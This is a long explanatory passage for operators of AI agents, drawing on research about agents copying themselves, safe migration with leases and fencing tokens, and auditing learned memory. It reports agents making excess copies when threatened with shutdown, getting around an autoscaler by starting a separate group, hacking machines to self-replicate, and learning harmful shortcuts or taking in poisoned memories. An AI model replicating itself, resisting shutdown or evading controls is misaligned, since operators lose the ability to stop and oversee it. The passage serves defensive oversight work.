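| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Fourteen of the 21 models made excess copies at least once in the load setting, and 11 did in the termination setting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled copying. That seems too strong, since a model was counted even if it made excess copies in only one run in ten. Only seven models made excess copies in at least half of their runs in the load setting, and eight did in the termination setting. The reversals in the table matter more to an operator, because they show that good behaviour in one situation may not carry over to another.

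The results also don't show that the agents wanted to survive. Their instructions were to keep a service running, and success in the termination setting required setting up a new group of instances elsewhere in the cluster. Some of the excess copying looks like ordinary overprovisioning by software that didn't check whether its first attempt had worked. The agents also had direct rights over the cluster, without the access controls a large company would normally use, though Zhang and colleagues point out that many small teams do give agents such rights.

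In a further test with four of the models, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the load task that forbade the agent to use any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in two runs instead of nine. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning turned off, still made copies in nine runs of ten. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped entirely, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten runs. When they added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini made copies in three runs instead of two, which is too small a change to mean much. A written ban can't replace withholding the right to create copies.

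*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) presents the same termination scenario. The report includes tests of newer models on other risks, but its figures for copying match those of Zhang and colleagues and cover the same older models, so it isn't independent confirmation. In one run it describes, the agent first added instances to its original group, but the automatic process kept removing them. The agent then started a separate group, which the process did not cover. A stop that targets one named group can fail in the same way, which is a reason to block the whole family.

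### Can an agent copy itself to another machine?

In those tests, the copies stayed within one cluster, where the operator could still find them. Other studies test whether an AI system can install a working copy of itself on a separate machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 systems ten trials each at this task, and 11 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% with a model of 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) to 70% with one of 123 billion. The experimenters told the systems to copy themselves and gave them access to the target machine, so the main result measures ability. The paper also describes runs in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to.

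They mainly used models whose weights, or parameter files, anyone can download. This matters to an operator because a copy that carries its own weights can run without a developer's servers. If the battery agent instead uses a model on those servers, each of its copies has to call them, and closing the account cuts all the copies off from the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 types of task related to self-replication, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The tasks come from *RepliBench*, the Institute's set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. They are simplified and test separate steps, such as obtaining a server. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. The Institute argues that a model that can't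 do all these tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but does not claim that passing them proves it can. At the time of the report, it had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence by instructing agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working AI system there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), compared with 2 of 36 for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36, while GPT-5 never did in 47 runs. These figures leave out refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts, so its success rate across all attempts was 15%.

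The Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, so they installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. Agents running on open models did copy themselves, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate trial, it spread from one machine to three others in under three hours. Each new copy installed the next, with no human help after the first prompt.

The agents knew which machine to attack and met no further defences once they had exploited its single weakness. Each target also had the expensive processors that large models need, which few internet servers have. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network would be hard to miss. Air and colleagues partly answer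 this point by noting that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. An alert for large transfers would probably work well at the battery company, which has no reason to move files of that size, but it would be much less useful at an AI laboratory.

Smaller models would be easier to hide and could run on more machines. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported experiments with household devices connected to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the full sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic forecast that small models could do so by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

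Operators should still look for unwanted copies on their own systems first. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks unauthorised copying may be more likely where someone has already set up servers to run powerful models. Elsewhere, a copy needs lasting access to servers and usually a way to pay for them (a later section covers agents that buy their own). If a copy leaves the company's systems, revoking its keys or letting its lease expire can keep it out of the company's trading and bank accounts, but neither will shut it down.

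## How can an agent be moved without running twice?

An operator can move an agent safely by removing the old instance's ability to act before starting the new one. The operator can't always kill the old process or confirm that it is dead, because its server may have stopped responding. The dependable method is to have the gateway accept actions from only one instance at a time.

A company may move an agent because the server fails, needs maintenance or costs too much, or because the company is changing its cloud provider or the country where it keeps its data. Some moves happen without anyone at the company deciding on them. Cloudflare's platform, for example, chooses where each agent runs and restarts it after a crash or an update.

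### The steps of a move

1. Quiet the agent. The operator holds back new work and waits for a gap between actions. *TenonAgent* (2026), a design for unloading agents and rebuilding them later, treats a gap as safe only if the last action and every process it started have ended and their outcomes are on record. No later step may rely on an open connection or a program left running. If any condition fails, the agent stays where it is.
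2. Save a checkpoint. If nothing is running, the agent's files and database are enough. Otherwise the checkpoint also needs the contents of working memory, and the operator has to restore both parts together, as *DeltaBox* (2026) explains. *Planarian* (2026) uses one tool to write the running processes to disk and another to take a snapshot of the file system.
3. Transfer the checkpoint. The new host compares each file with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
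4. Issue new credentials. The vault gives the new instance its own keys and cancels the old ones. Copying the old keys would leave two holders.
5. Start the new instance without permission to act. It compares its notes with the records of the market, the bank and the site controller, which may have changed since the checkpoint.
6. Verify. Someone confirms that the limits, alarms and stop controls work on the new host, and only then opens the gateway to the new instance.
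7. Retire the old instance. The operator deletes its process, alarms and restart rules, but closes its registry entry only when every action it sent has a known outcome. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) uses a similar rule to retire old versions of an agent's tools.

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that automates much of this for agents on small computers near sensors and machines. The software stops the agent first, so the checkpoint includes anything the agent writes while shutting down. The old host keeps its copy until the new one confirms that the agent has started. If no confirmation comes, the software tells the new host to drop its copy and restarts the agent on the old host. In a single demonstration run, an agent that counted how often a camera detected a person moved from a laptop to a Raspberry Pi and kept its count.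 The paper reports no systematic measurements.

If no confirmation arrives from the new host, the agent may have failed to start there, or it may have started and only the message was lost. In the second case, if the instruction to discard the copy is also lost, restarting the original leaves two instances running.

After a failure, the operator may have only an older checkpoint, and the restored agent may repeat something it has already done. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that recognised duplicate payments by their reference number. In all ten trials, the restored agent made the payment again under a new reference, and the bank paid twice. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. The paper proposes using a second AI model to compare new requests with a log of past ones, but does not test it. Where a payment has an invoice number,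 it is simpler to have ordinary software build the reference from that number.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also bring back old permissions. When *Agent libOS* (2026) starts a new agent from a checkpoint, it discards pending actions, rechecks every permission and never restores a revoked one. Such safeguards seem rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found only 27 that offer any way to roll an agent back, and it warns that rollback can repeat payments.

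### Leases and sequence numbers

Suppose the battery agent's server drops off the network and the company starts a new instance elsewhere. The old instance may still be running and may reconnect. If both have working keys, each could sell the same 5 MWh for this evening, and the company would have to deliver 10 MWh.

In most cases, a lease prevents an agent from running twice by giving one instance the exclusive right to use an account for a limited time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the method for workstations that kept copies of files from a shared server. If a workstation crashed, it could delay changes to a file only until its lease ran out.

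With a 30-second lease, the old instance must stop acting 30 seconds after it sent its last successful renewal request. But its clock may run slow. If it can differ from the lease service's clock by at most one second over that time, the old instance may continue for up to 31 seconds. The lease service therefore waits 31 seconds after the last renewal before it gives the lease to the new instance, and nobody has to reach the old server.

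Gray and Cheriton put the safety margin on the holder's side instead. If t is the length of the lease, d the delay in receiving it and ε the allowance for clock error, the holder can use the lease for

t − d − ε

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that is 30 − 0.2 − 1 = 28.8 seconds. The dangerous clock faults are a fast clock at the lease service, which lets the new instance in early, and a slow clock at the holder. The opposite faults only waste time. If the lease service crashes, it must still honour the leases it granted before. The simplest way to do this is to grant no leases after a restart until the longest of the earlier ones must have expired.

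Short leases speed up recovery but work poorly with slow models. *Token Coherence* (2026), which uses a default lease of 30 seconds for agents that share documents, reports that the lease can expire while the model is still writing, causing the system to discard a valid change. The battery agent's harness could renew the lease while waiting for the model, then check it again before acting.

That check can still fail. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that pauses until its lease has expired, then carries on as if the lease were still valid. Checking the time before each action doesn't solve the problem, because the program can pause between the check and the action. Messages can also be delayed, as in an incident at GitHub where the network held up data for about 90 seconds.

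Kleppmann's solution is a number, called a fencing token or an epoch, that rises every time a process takes the lease. Every request carries the number, and the receiving system rejects any request whose number is lower than one it has already received. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents. The table shows how it would work for the battery agent.

| Time | Event |
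|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The old instance renews its lease, which has number 7 |
| 14:00:20 | It sends an order to sell 5 MWh, which the network delays; its server then drops out |
| 14:00:31 | The new instance gets the lease with number 8, and the gateway records the 8 |
| 14:00:40 | The new instance sells 5 MWh |
| 14:01:50 | The old order reaches the gateway with number 7, and the gateway refuses it |

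The gateway should get the new number from the lease service, not from the new instance's first order. Otherwise the gateway would accept an old order that arrived at 14:00:35.

Sequence numbers work only if something checks them. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for agents, issues such numbers, but its ordinary storage operations don't check them, so the numbers can't prevent two instances from writing at once. The market and the bank don't check them either, so every order has to pass through the gateway, which does. An order that the gateway released before the handover can still take effect afterwards, so the new instance has to look for it.

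An operator could skip the 31-second wait and issue number 8 immediately, since the gateway would refuse the old instance from then on. But the wait protects channels that don't check the number, such as email to suppliers. Increasing the number can also help enforce a policy change. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), a design for computing clusters, each increase cancels every lease, so all machines have to renew under the current rules. An evicted machine can never rejoin under the same identifier.

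### Limits, logs and alarms

An agent that works on its new server may still have lost part of its oversight, so the operator should check five things before opening the gateway.

| What must arrive | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Logs, including actions with no known outcome | The agent may repeat an action, and nobody can trace its earlier decisions |
| Limits already used up | The agent can spend the same allowance again |
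| Updated registry entry | A stop command may go to the old server |
| Alarms | A scheduled charge doesn't happen, or happens twice |
| A tested stop path | The stop button may not reach the new server |

On Cloudflare's platform, the top-level agent holds the alarm for all its helpers, so moving a helper alone could leave its alarm behind. An agent that sets its alarms every time it starts may also create duplicates, unless the developer uses the platform's option to prevent this.

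An engineer should test the stop path by stopping the new instance once before it receives live keys. The network cut has to cover the new machine, and the site controller has to accept the new instance's signals. A move that takes more than 60 seconds would trigger the battery's watchdog, so the company should schedule it for when the battery is idle.

Moving an agent can accidentally reset its daily spending cap. Suppose the battery agent may spend €10,000 a day and keeps the running total on its own server. In the morning it pays two invoices totalling €8,400. At noon the company moves it using a checkpoint from 06:00, when the running total was zero. The new instance can spend another €10,000, bringing the day's spending to €18,400, and a second move could allow €10,000 more.

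A change of time zone can have the same effect even if the total is transferred correctly. If the agent moves from Frankfurt to Virginia at 03:00 Frankfurt time, a cap that resets at local midnight will already have reset in Frankfurt and will reset again three hours later, at midnight in Virginia. The operator can avoid both problems by keeping the total at the bank or in a separate budget program and using a fixed time zone for resets.

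If a payment was under way during the move and the bank hasn't replied, the money has to stay deducted from the budget until the bank confirms that the payment failed, as with a shared budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how two workers could otherwise make three payments on a budget that covers only two.

Zhu and Wang prevent this by requiring the parts of a budget always to add up:

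available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money is in transit while it passes from one agent to another. It is reserved before a payment goes out, quarantined while the payment's outcome is unknown, committed once the payment is confirmed, and forfeited if nobody can ever find out the outcome. If the battery agent has paid €4,200 and has another €3,000 in payments without a reply, it arrives at its new server with €2,800 to spend rather than €5,800, because the €3,000 is quarantined. Zhu and Wang tested the rule with formal checks and simulated crashes, not with live agents or real payments.

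### Replacing the model

Replacing an agent's model while keeping its memory is also a move, even if the agent stays on the same server. When Zhao and Zhao replaced an agent's model, its records survived. Two newer experiments examined what a new model does with inherited records.

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open models write notes on 48 invented histories. Each model then answered questions using its own notes and using the other's.

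| Model answering | Correct with its own notes | Correct with the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Qwen did worse with Llama's notes because they left out more facts, while Llama did better with Qwen's. The average change was small and would have hidden both effects. When the models recorded facts in a fixed format instead, swapping the records changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Goyal and Ray had designed the format to suit the test, so it may help a real agent less.

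Lost facts were hard to recover. Rewriting the inherited notes never restored a model to 90% of the score it got with its own notes. Rebuilding the notes from the full history worked in 34 of 48 cases with Qwen and in none with Llama, which reached its output limit before finishing. An operator should therefore keep the full log and record commitments, such as unpaid invoices, in fixed fields.

An upgrade may also replace the software that searches the notes. In Goyal and Ray's test, converting the whole search index raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but converting half of it added only 5.0 points. The half-converted index produced no error message. Similarly, nothing stopped Knight Capital from trading with one server out of date.

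A model that takes over another model's history can also pick up its habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. On the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and verification more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned them almost as rarely as the smaller model did. Choi and colleagues counted words in the model's reasoning here, not overspending, but the result is a reason not to assume that a stronger model will be more careful.

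Summarising the history before the swap weakened the inherited habits and raised the larger model's average success rate from 23.7% to 29.9%. When the smaller model took over instead, summarising cut its rate from 28.6% to 14.7%, perhaps because the summary removed useful examples. Both experiments used open models. Choi and colleagues passed on the full history, including the model's reasoning, so the effect may be weaker for an agent that keeps only short notes.

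After a model change, the operator should treat earlier approvals of the agent as void. Staff can have a test copy without live keys redo the work of past days using the inherited notes, then compare its decisions with the old model's (the next section covers test methods). AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* recommends releasing the new version in stages and automatically returning to the old one if results get worse. The operator should also test that return, because it is another model change and the old model will be reading notes that the new one wrote.

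### Trust in the new host

In the 1990s, researchers and companies built mobile agents, programs that could move between computers in the middle of a task. In General Magic's Telescript, an agent could travel to a shop's server to compare prices, carrying a permit that limited its lifetime and resource use. Security was one of the main obstacles, because a dishonest shop could read or alter any program that ran on its server. Today's agents usually move between servers that their operator owns or rents, but whoever controls a server can still read or alter the agents running on it.

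A checkpoint can expose secrets because it copies the agent's working memory, including any key in use and any supplier emails the agent has open. The operator should encrypt the checkpoint, keep keys in a vault and cancel any key the checkpoint might contain.

Attestation lets a host prove which software it is running. A chip in the server computes a hash of the software as it starts and signs the result. The vault checks the hash against a list of approved versions and releases the agent's keys only if it matches. Some processors also encrypt working memory so that the cloud provider's staff can't read it. Attestation doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws, and it is no evidence that the agent will make good decisions.

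The operator also has to be careful with what a host sends back. In the system that Kasnesis and colleagues built, the main computer always restarts a returning agent from its own copy of the program, never from code that the host sends. But the host does return the agent's notes, and a compromised host could have added false ones, so someone should review them before the agent uses them.

The law may limit where an agent can be moved. The EU's data protection regulation restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, and a checkpoint may contain such data, such as in a contractor's emails. Governments can also restrict who controls infrastructure. In 2024, Lithuania passed a law to block Chinese suppliers from remotely accessing the control systems of solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts.

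An automatic restart in a foreign data centre could break such a rule even if nobody decided to move the agent. The service that creates instances can prevent this by refusing any location that isn't on an approved list. The list should also cover the model's servers, because each call to the model may include text from the agent's notes.

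## How can an operator audit what an agent has learned?

An operator can audit what an agent has learned by tracking every change to its memory and comparing how it handles the same cases with and without that memory. Reading the memory isn't enough, because a note that looks harmless can change behaviour in unexpected ways and some learning isn't recorded in notes. Tests can also miss faults, since one too rare to appear in a few hundred runs could still occur many times a day if the agent handles enough cases.

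Suppose the battery company requires its agent to keep 2 MWh unsold each evening in case a cabinet fails (the figures are again invented). One evening the agent sells the reserve anyway. No cabinet fails, the company earns an extra €180, and the agent records a success. After 60 such evenings, it adds the note "Reserve not needed on ordinary evenings."

The note is wrong, although everything the agent has seen supports it. On about one evening in 100, a cabinet fails while power is scarce, and the company must pay €12,000 for each missing MWh. Without the reserve, such an evening costs it €24,000. That averages €240 per evening, which is more than the €180 it gains by not holding the reserve. But the probability of 60 evenings without such a failure is 0.99^60, or about 55%, so more than half of agents that tried this shortcut for 60 evenings would see only profit.

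### Where to look for learning

| Where the learning is | Example from the battery agent | Can an auditor read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Further training on past trades makes the model readier to sell | No, only tests show the effect |
| Written notes | The note about the reserve | Yes |
| Stored examples | Records of 60 profitable evenings | Yes, but their combined effect needs a test |
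| Tools the agent wrote | A pricing script that leaves out the reserve | Yes, but how the agent uses them needs a test |
| Instructions the agent wrote | A checklist with no step for the reserve | Yes, though a missing step is easy to overlook |
| Habits from earlier text or other agents | The agent copies another agent's pattern of selling everything | The text is readable, but only tests show the habit |

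An operator that uses a model on a developer's servers can't inspect the weights and may not notice when they change, so it should ask for a fixed model version.

An audit of the tools an agent has written needs both a review of the code and tests of how the agent uses it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to write a tool, and the second called for reusing it in a situation where carelessness could cause a security problem. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In 34.5% of cases, the tool itself was flawed, which a code review might find. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent left out a necessary check when using it.

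### When success teaches the wrong lesson

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's own learning leads to harmful behaviour that nobody intended. In one simulation, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B served customers for 100 rounds, drawing on a memory of past exchanges. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. The logs show that it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on, it linked refunds with good ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure a rate, but the episode suggests that a single rewarded mistake can change an agent's behaviour.

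They also wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which the agent's memory of past successes favoured a shortcut. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took actions that harmed the user or the company in more than 60% of the cases, but no model did so without the memory. When the researchers told the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, the average rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because every case included a history that favoured a shortcut.

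A memory can also make an agent less cautious even when every entry in it is harmless. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents based on seven models, which collected experience from harmless web and household tasks and then received harmful requests. On all three test sets, all seven carried out more of these requests than before. On one set, the rate rose from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o. When extra instructions of the same length replaced the experience, the rates stayed close to their original level, so longer prompts did not cause the increase.

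This probably happens because records of completed tasks show an agent how to act but seldom when to hold back. Adding records of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then also refused some legitimate requests. The battery agent's memory has the same gap, with 60 records of profitable sales and none of a good decision not to sell.

Biased feedback can strengthen a bad lesson. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a memory that mixed sound and misleading procedures, while a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe but costly work. Over three rounds, the share of unsafe runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 73.5% to 94.0%. Without the feedback, it ended at 84.3%. Safety instructions lowered the final share with feedback to 89.1%, and a tool for correcting the memory lowered it further, to 85.5%. The battery agent gets similar feedback, because it sees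 the extra profit every evening but the penalty only three or four times a year.

### Drift over long runs

Newer models resist some kinds of drift better than older ones. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of whether agents keep to their goals, found some drift in every agent it tested. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach in a simulated stock market, where agents had to maximise profit while messages urged them to favour low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models tested kept to their goal for 30 steps.

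Some of the newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini and could see its history. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with step-by-step reasoning turned on, usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. This ranking is tentative because all the takeovers began from one recorded history, with ten runs per experiment. The result fits with the inherited shopping habits that Choi and colleagues observed. An auditor should therefore read an agent's recent history as well as its notes, including any text it received from other agents.

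An agent can also drift because one of its rules disappears from its context window. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a ban on purchases above $100, then asked them to do something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule while the full history was in its context window. After the software summarised the history, the models broke rules in 30% of runs. In a closer analysis, five of the models never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 38% of the rules it dropped.

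The problem mostly affected company-specific rules, because models tend to refuse obviously dangerous requests anyway. A reserve margin is this kind of rule. Adding the rule back after every summary stopped all the violations in Chen's main test. An auditor should compare the instructions the model currently receives with the approved list, because reading the agent's notes wouldn't reveal a missing rule.

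A rise in violations does not prove that an agent's memory is the cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the US energy company, as the company headed towards collapse. Violations such as leaks of confidential information increased, but they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the emails had become more sensitive.

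The researchers gave the agent the same set of requests with read-only copies of its memory from different points in time. They counted a violation only if the agent avoided it when run without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry. Violations still increased as the memory grew, although nobody had planted anything in it. The researchers also built a monitor that examines the retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught 97% and 98% of violations in two tests on new requests, though these figures don't count false alarms.

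### Corrupted memory

An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory by placing false information in something the agent will read. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) tested 310 such cases with 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model, including GPT-5.5. On average, the false information stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and later led to a harmful action in 50.3%. In one example, a payment procedure is valid only until 30 June. If the agent stores the procedure without its end date, it may pay an invoice to an obsolete account in July.

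*MemPoison* (2026), which tested ten agents, reports that false memory entries caused more corruption when they came from other agents or from tools than when they came from users. *MemoryDojo* (2026) reports that planted entries had less effect in a memory already full of ordinary history, though they still worked. A long-running agent may therefore be slightly harder to mislead than a new one, but its operator has many more entries to search.

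### An audit in five steps

These experiments suggest the following procedure. No one seems to have published a trial of the whole sequence.

1. Record where each memory came from. For every entry, the software should store the date, the source, the event behind it, any expiry date and the later decisions that used it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends similar records. They have to exist before the audit, because without them an auditor can see what the memory contains now but not how it shaped a past action, as *Always-On Agents* points out. In the example, the note about the reserve traces back to 60 evenings, and no cabinet failed on any of them.
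2. Compare snapshots. The auditor compares the agent's current notes, examples, tools and instructions with the last approved copy. The agents that Cloos and colleagues studied rarely deleted notes, so reading only the changes saves a lot of time. The comparison turns up the new note, the 60 stored examples and an edit to the pricing script that removed the reserve.
3. Replay past cases with and without the memory. Both runs should use the same model, settings and market data, in a simulator with no live keys. On 100 past evenings, the battery agent sells the reserve 94 times with its memory and never without it. The auditor can then test the new entries separately to find which ones matter.
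4. Test rare and stressful cases. Past evenings contain few failures, so the auditor creates some, such as a cabinet that fails at 18:30 when power is scarce. The agent has already sold the reserve and can't deliver. These tests show that a fault exists but not how often it would occur, because the auditor chose difficult cases on purpose.
5. Remove suspect entries and test again. The auditor deletes the note from a test copy, but the agent still sells the reserve because the script and the examples remain. After she removes those too, it keeps the reserve. She then checks that it still has the useful note about cabinet 7, and repairs the live agent in the same way.

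The records in the first step take some effort but seem practical. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system whose logs let people reconstruct its decisions over 23 days of use, though the paper calls its evidence limited. An agent's own references are less reliable because they can omit part of the history behind a memory, as *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) explains. An auditor should therefore search the full log before rejecting a note as unfounded. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for coding agents, uses a separate conversation to review each task afterwards and report whether the agent violated a stored rule or changed its work because of one. This review can find violations the agent didn't mention, but it runs in the same system as the agent and may make the same mistakes.

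Removing a bad memory often damages good ones. In the *MemSecBench* tests by Chen and colleagues, agents removed or neutralised the false information in 86.3% of the corrupted cases, but did so while keeping every useful memory in only 56.1%. The latter rate ranged from 21% to 93% across 24 set-ups, and the same memory system produced both extremes when paired with different harnesses and models. An operator therefore has to test repairs on its own set-up.

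Automatic repair also fails when a false instruction is part of an otherwise correct entry. *memorywire* (2026) tested recovery from 30 planted entries and found that records of origin and the ability to roll back helped most, while scanning the text for suspicious content barely helped. It recommends quarantining mixed entries for human review. For instance, if a note combines a supplier's correct phone number with a wrong account number, a reviewer can keep the phone number and delete the account number.

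A deleted memory can also survive elsewhere. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) names incomplete removal as the main risk when an agent has to forget something. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair the summaries, tools and copies derived from a bad entry, or on what happens once the agent resumes learning. The company should therefore check the copies at its other sites. It should also repeat the test after a few weeks, because the agent still earns more by selling the reserve and may learn the same shortcut again.

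### What 300 clean replays can prove

Suppose the auditor replays 300 cases with the repaired agent and finds no violation. Let p be the true probability of a violation in each case. If the cases are independent, the probability of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore can't rule out a violation rate of about 1%. If the agent adjusts the battery's output every nine seconds, it takes nearly 10,000 actions a day, and a rate of 1% would mean about 100 violations a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. The highest rate the test can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent replays without a violation, so the auditor would need about 30,000 such replays to bring it down to one violation a day.

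Replaying a case adds much less information than testing a new one, because replays are seldom independent. An auditor with records of only 30 evenings might replay each one ten times, but the prices, faults and notes would be the same each time. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each of its tasks four times to see whether agents went beyond what the user had authorised. Among tasks where agents did so at least once, they did so in about 83–86% of runs on average.

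The formula for correlated copies also applies to repeated replays. If each evening is replayed ten times and r is the correlation between replays of the same evening, 300 replays give roughly as much information as 300 / (1 + 9r) independent ones.

| 300 clean replays | Equivalent independent replays | 95% upper bound | Possible violations in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated cases | 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
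| 30 evenings, ten replays each, r = 0.8 | 37 | 7.9% | 790 |
| 30 evenings, ten identical results each | 30 | 9.5% | 950 |

The 30 evenings may also resemble one another, because neighbouring days have similar weather and prices. Any error in the simulator affects every replay, and the simulator can't fully show how other traders would have reacted to different orders. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may alter their behaviour during an evaluation, so the simulator should look as much like the real market as possible.

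The audit result is even less reliable if the market changes. Suppose the agent breaks a rule on 10% of evenings when power is scarce and never at other times. If 1% of evenings are scarce, it breaks the rule on 0.1% of all evenings, and an audit of 300 independent replays would find no violation about three times in four. If a large power station then closes and 10% of evenings become scarce, the overall rate rises to 1% even though the agent hasn't changed. An operator should repeat the audit when market conditions change, even if the agent's memory is the same.

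A fixed check is better than more replays for a rule as simple as the reserve. The gateway can block any sale that would leave less than 2 MWh in the battery, whatever the agent has learned. Replays are more useful for decisions that are hard to reduce to a limit, such as which supplier to trust.

### Freeze, review or reset?

After an audit, the operator can freeze the agent's learning, allow only reviewed changes or reset the memory on a schedule. No one seems to have published a direct comparison of the three.

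A frozen agent can read its approved memory but can't add lessons to it, though it still has to record task progress, such as unpaid invoices. Freezing keeps test results relevant longest, because the agent that trades tomorrow has the same lessons as the one that passed the audit. It suits an agent whose mistakes are expensive and whose work changes little. But an agent frozen in May could not have learned in June that cabinet 7 runs hot. Freezing also preserves any fault the audit missed. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents became less safe even when their memory was fixed and contained harmless experience.

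Under a review policy, the agent proposes each lesson and the operator decides whether to admit it to memory. A fact with a clear source and an expiry date, such as a supplier's holiday closure, can pass quickly. Anything that changes a rule, a limit or a tool needs a person's approval and a new test. The company could accept the note about cabinet 7 the same day and reject the one about the reserve. The policy depends on careful reviewers, but if 40 copies each propose five notes a day, a reviewer who has to judge all 200 may start approving them without much thought. Notes that look harmless individually can also be harmful in combination, so the company should still test the whole memory periodically.

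A scheduled reset returns the agent to an approved memory every week or month. Its main advantage is removing bad lessons that nobody has noticed. If the battery agent adopts its shortcut only after 60 quiet evenings, a monthly reset would prevent that. The simulated customer-service agent changed after a single refund, so a reset would only limit how long the damage lasted. Resets also erase useful lessons, and the operator has to preserve unfinished work and keep the old memory for auditors. Summarising the history is not a substitute for a reset. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that summarising did not reliably undo changes in how models behaved during long coding sessions, though its main results rest on one representative session.

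Reviewed learning is probably the best default for the battery agent, because the equipment and suppliers keep changing. The company could freeze the agent's tools and rules, and reset its memory each month to the latest approved version.

### Current rules on changed algorithms and models

Existing rules on retesting assume that a person decides to change a system. The European Commission's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, which is still in force in the EU, requires investment firms to test an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. A person designated by senior management must approve the update. Firms must also record what each material change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it.

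An agent that edits its own pricing script could make a substantial update that nobody has approved. A written note might also count as a substantial update if it changes how much the agent sells, but the regulation doesn't mention such cases. Freezing the agent's learning fits the rule most easily. Letting the agent learn under review can also fit if the firm treats each significant change as an update and tests it first. A reset returns the agent to a tested version, but if the agent can learn freely between resets, it may trade on untested lessons for weeks.

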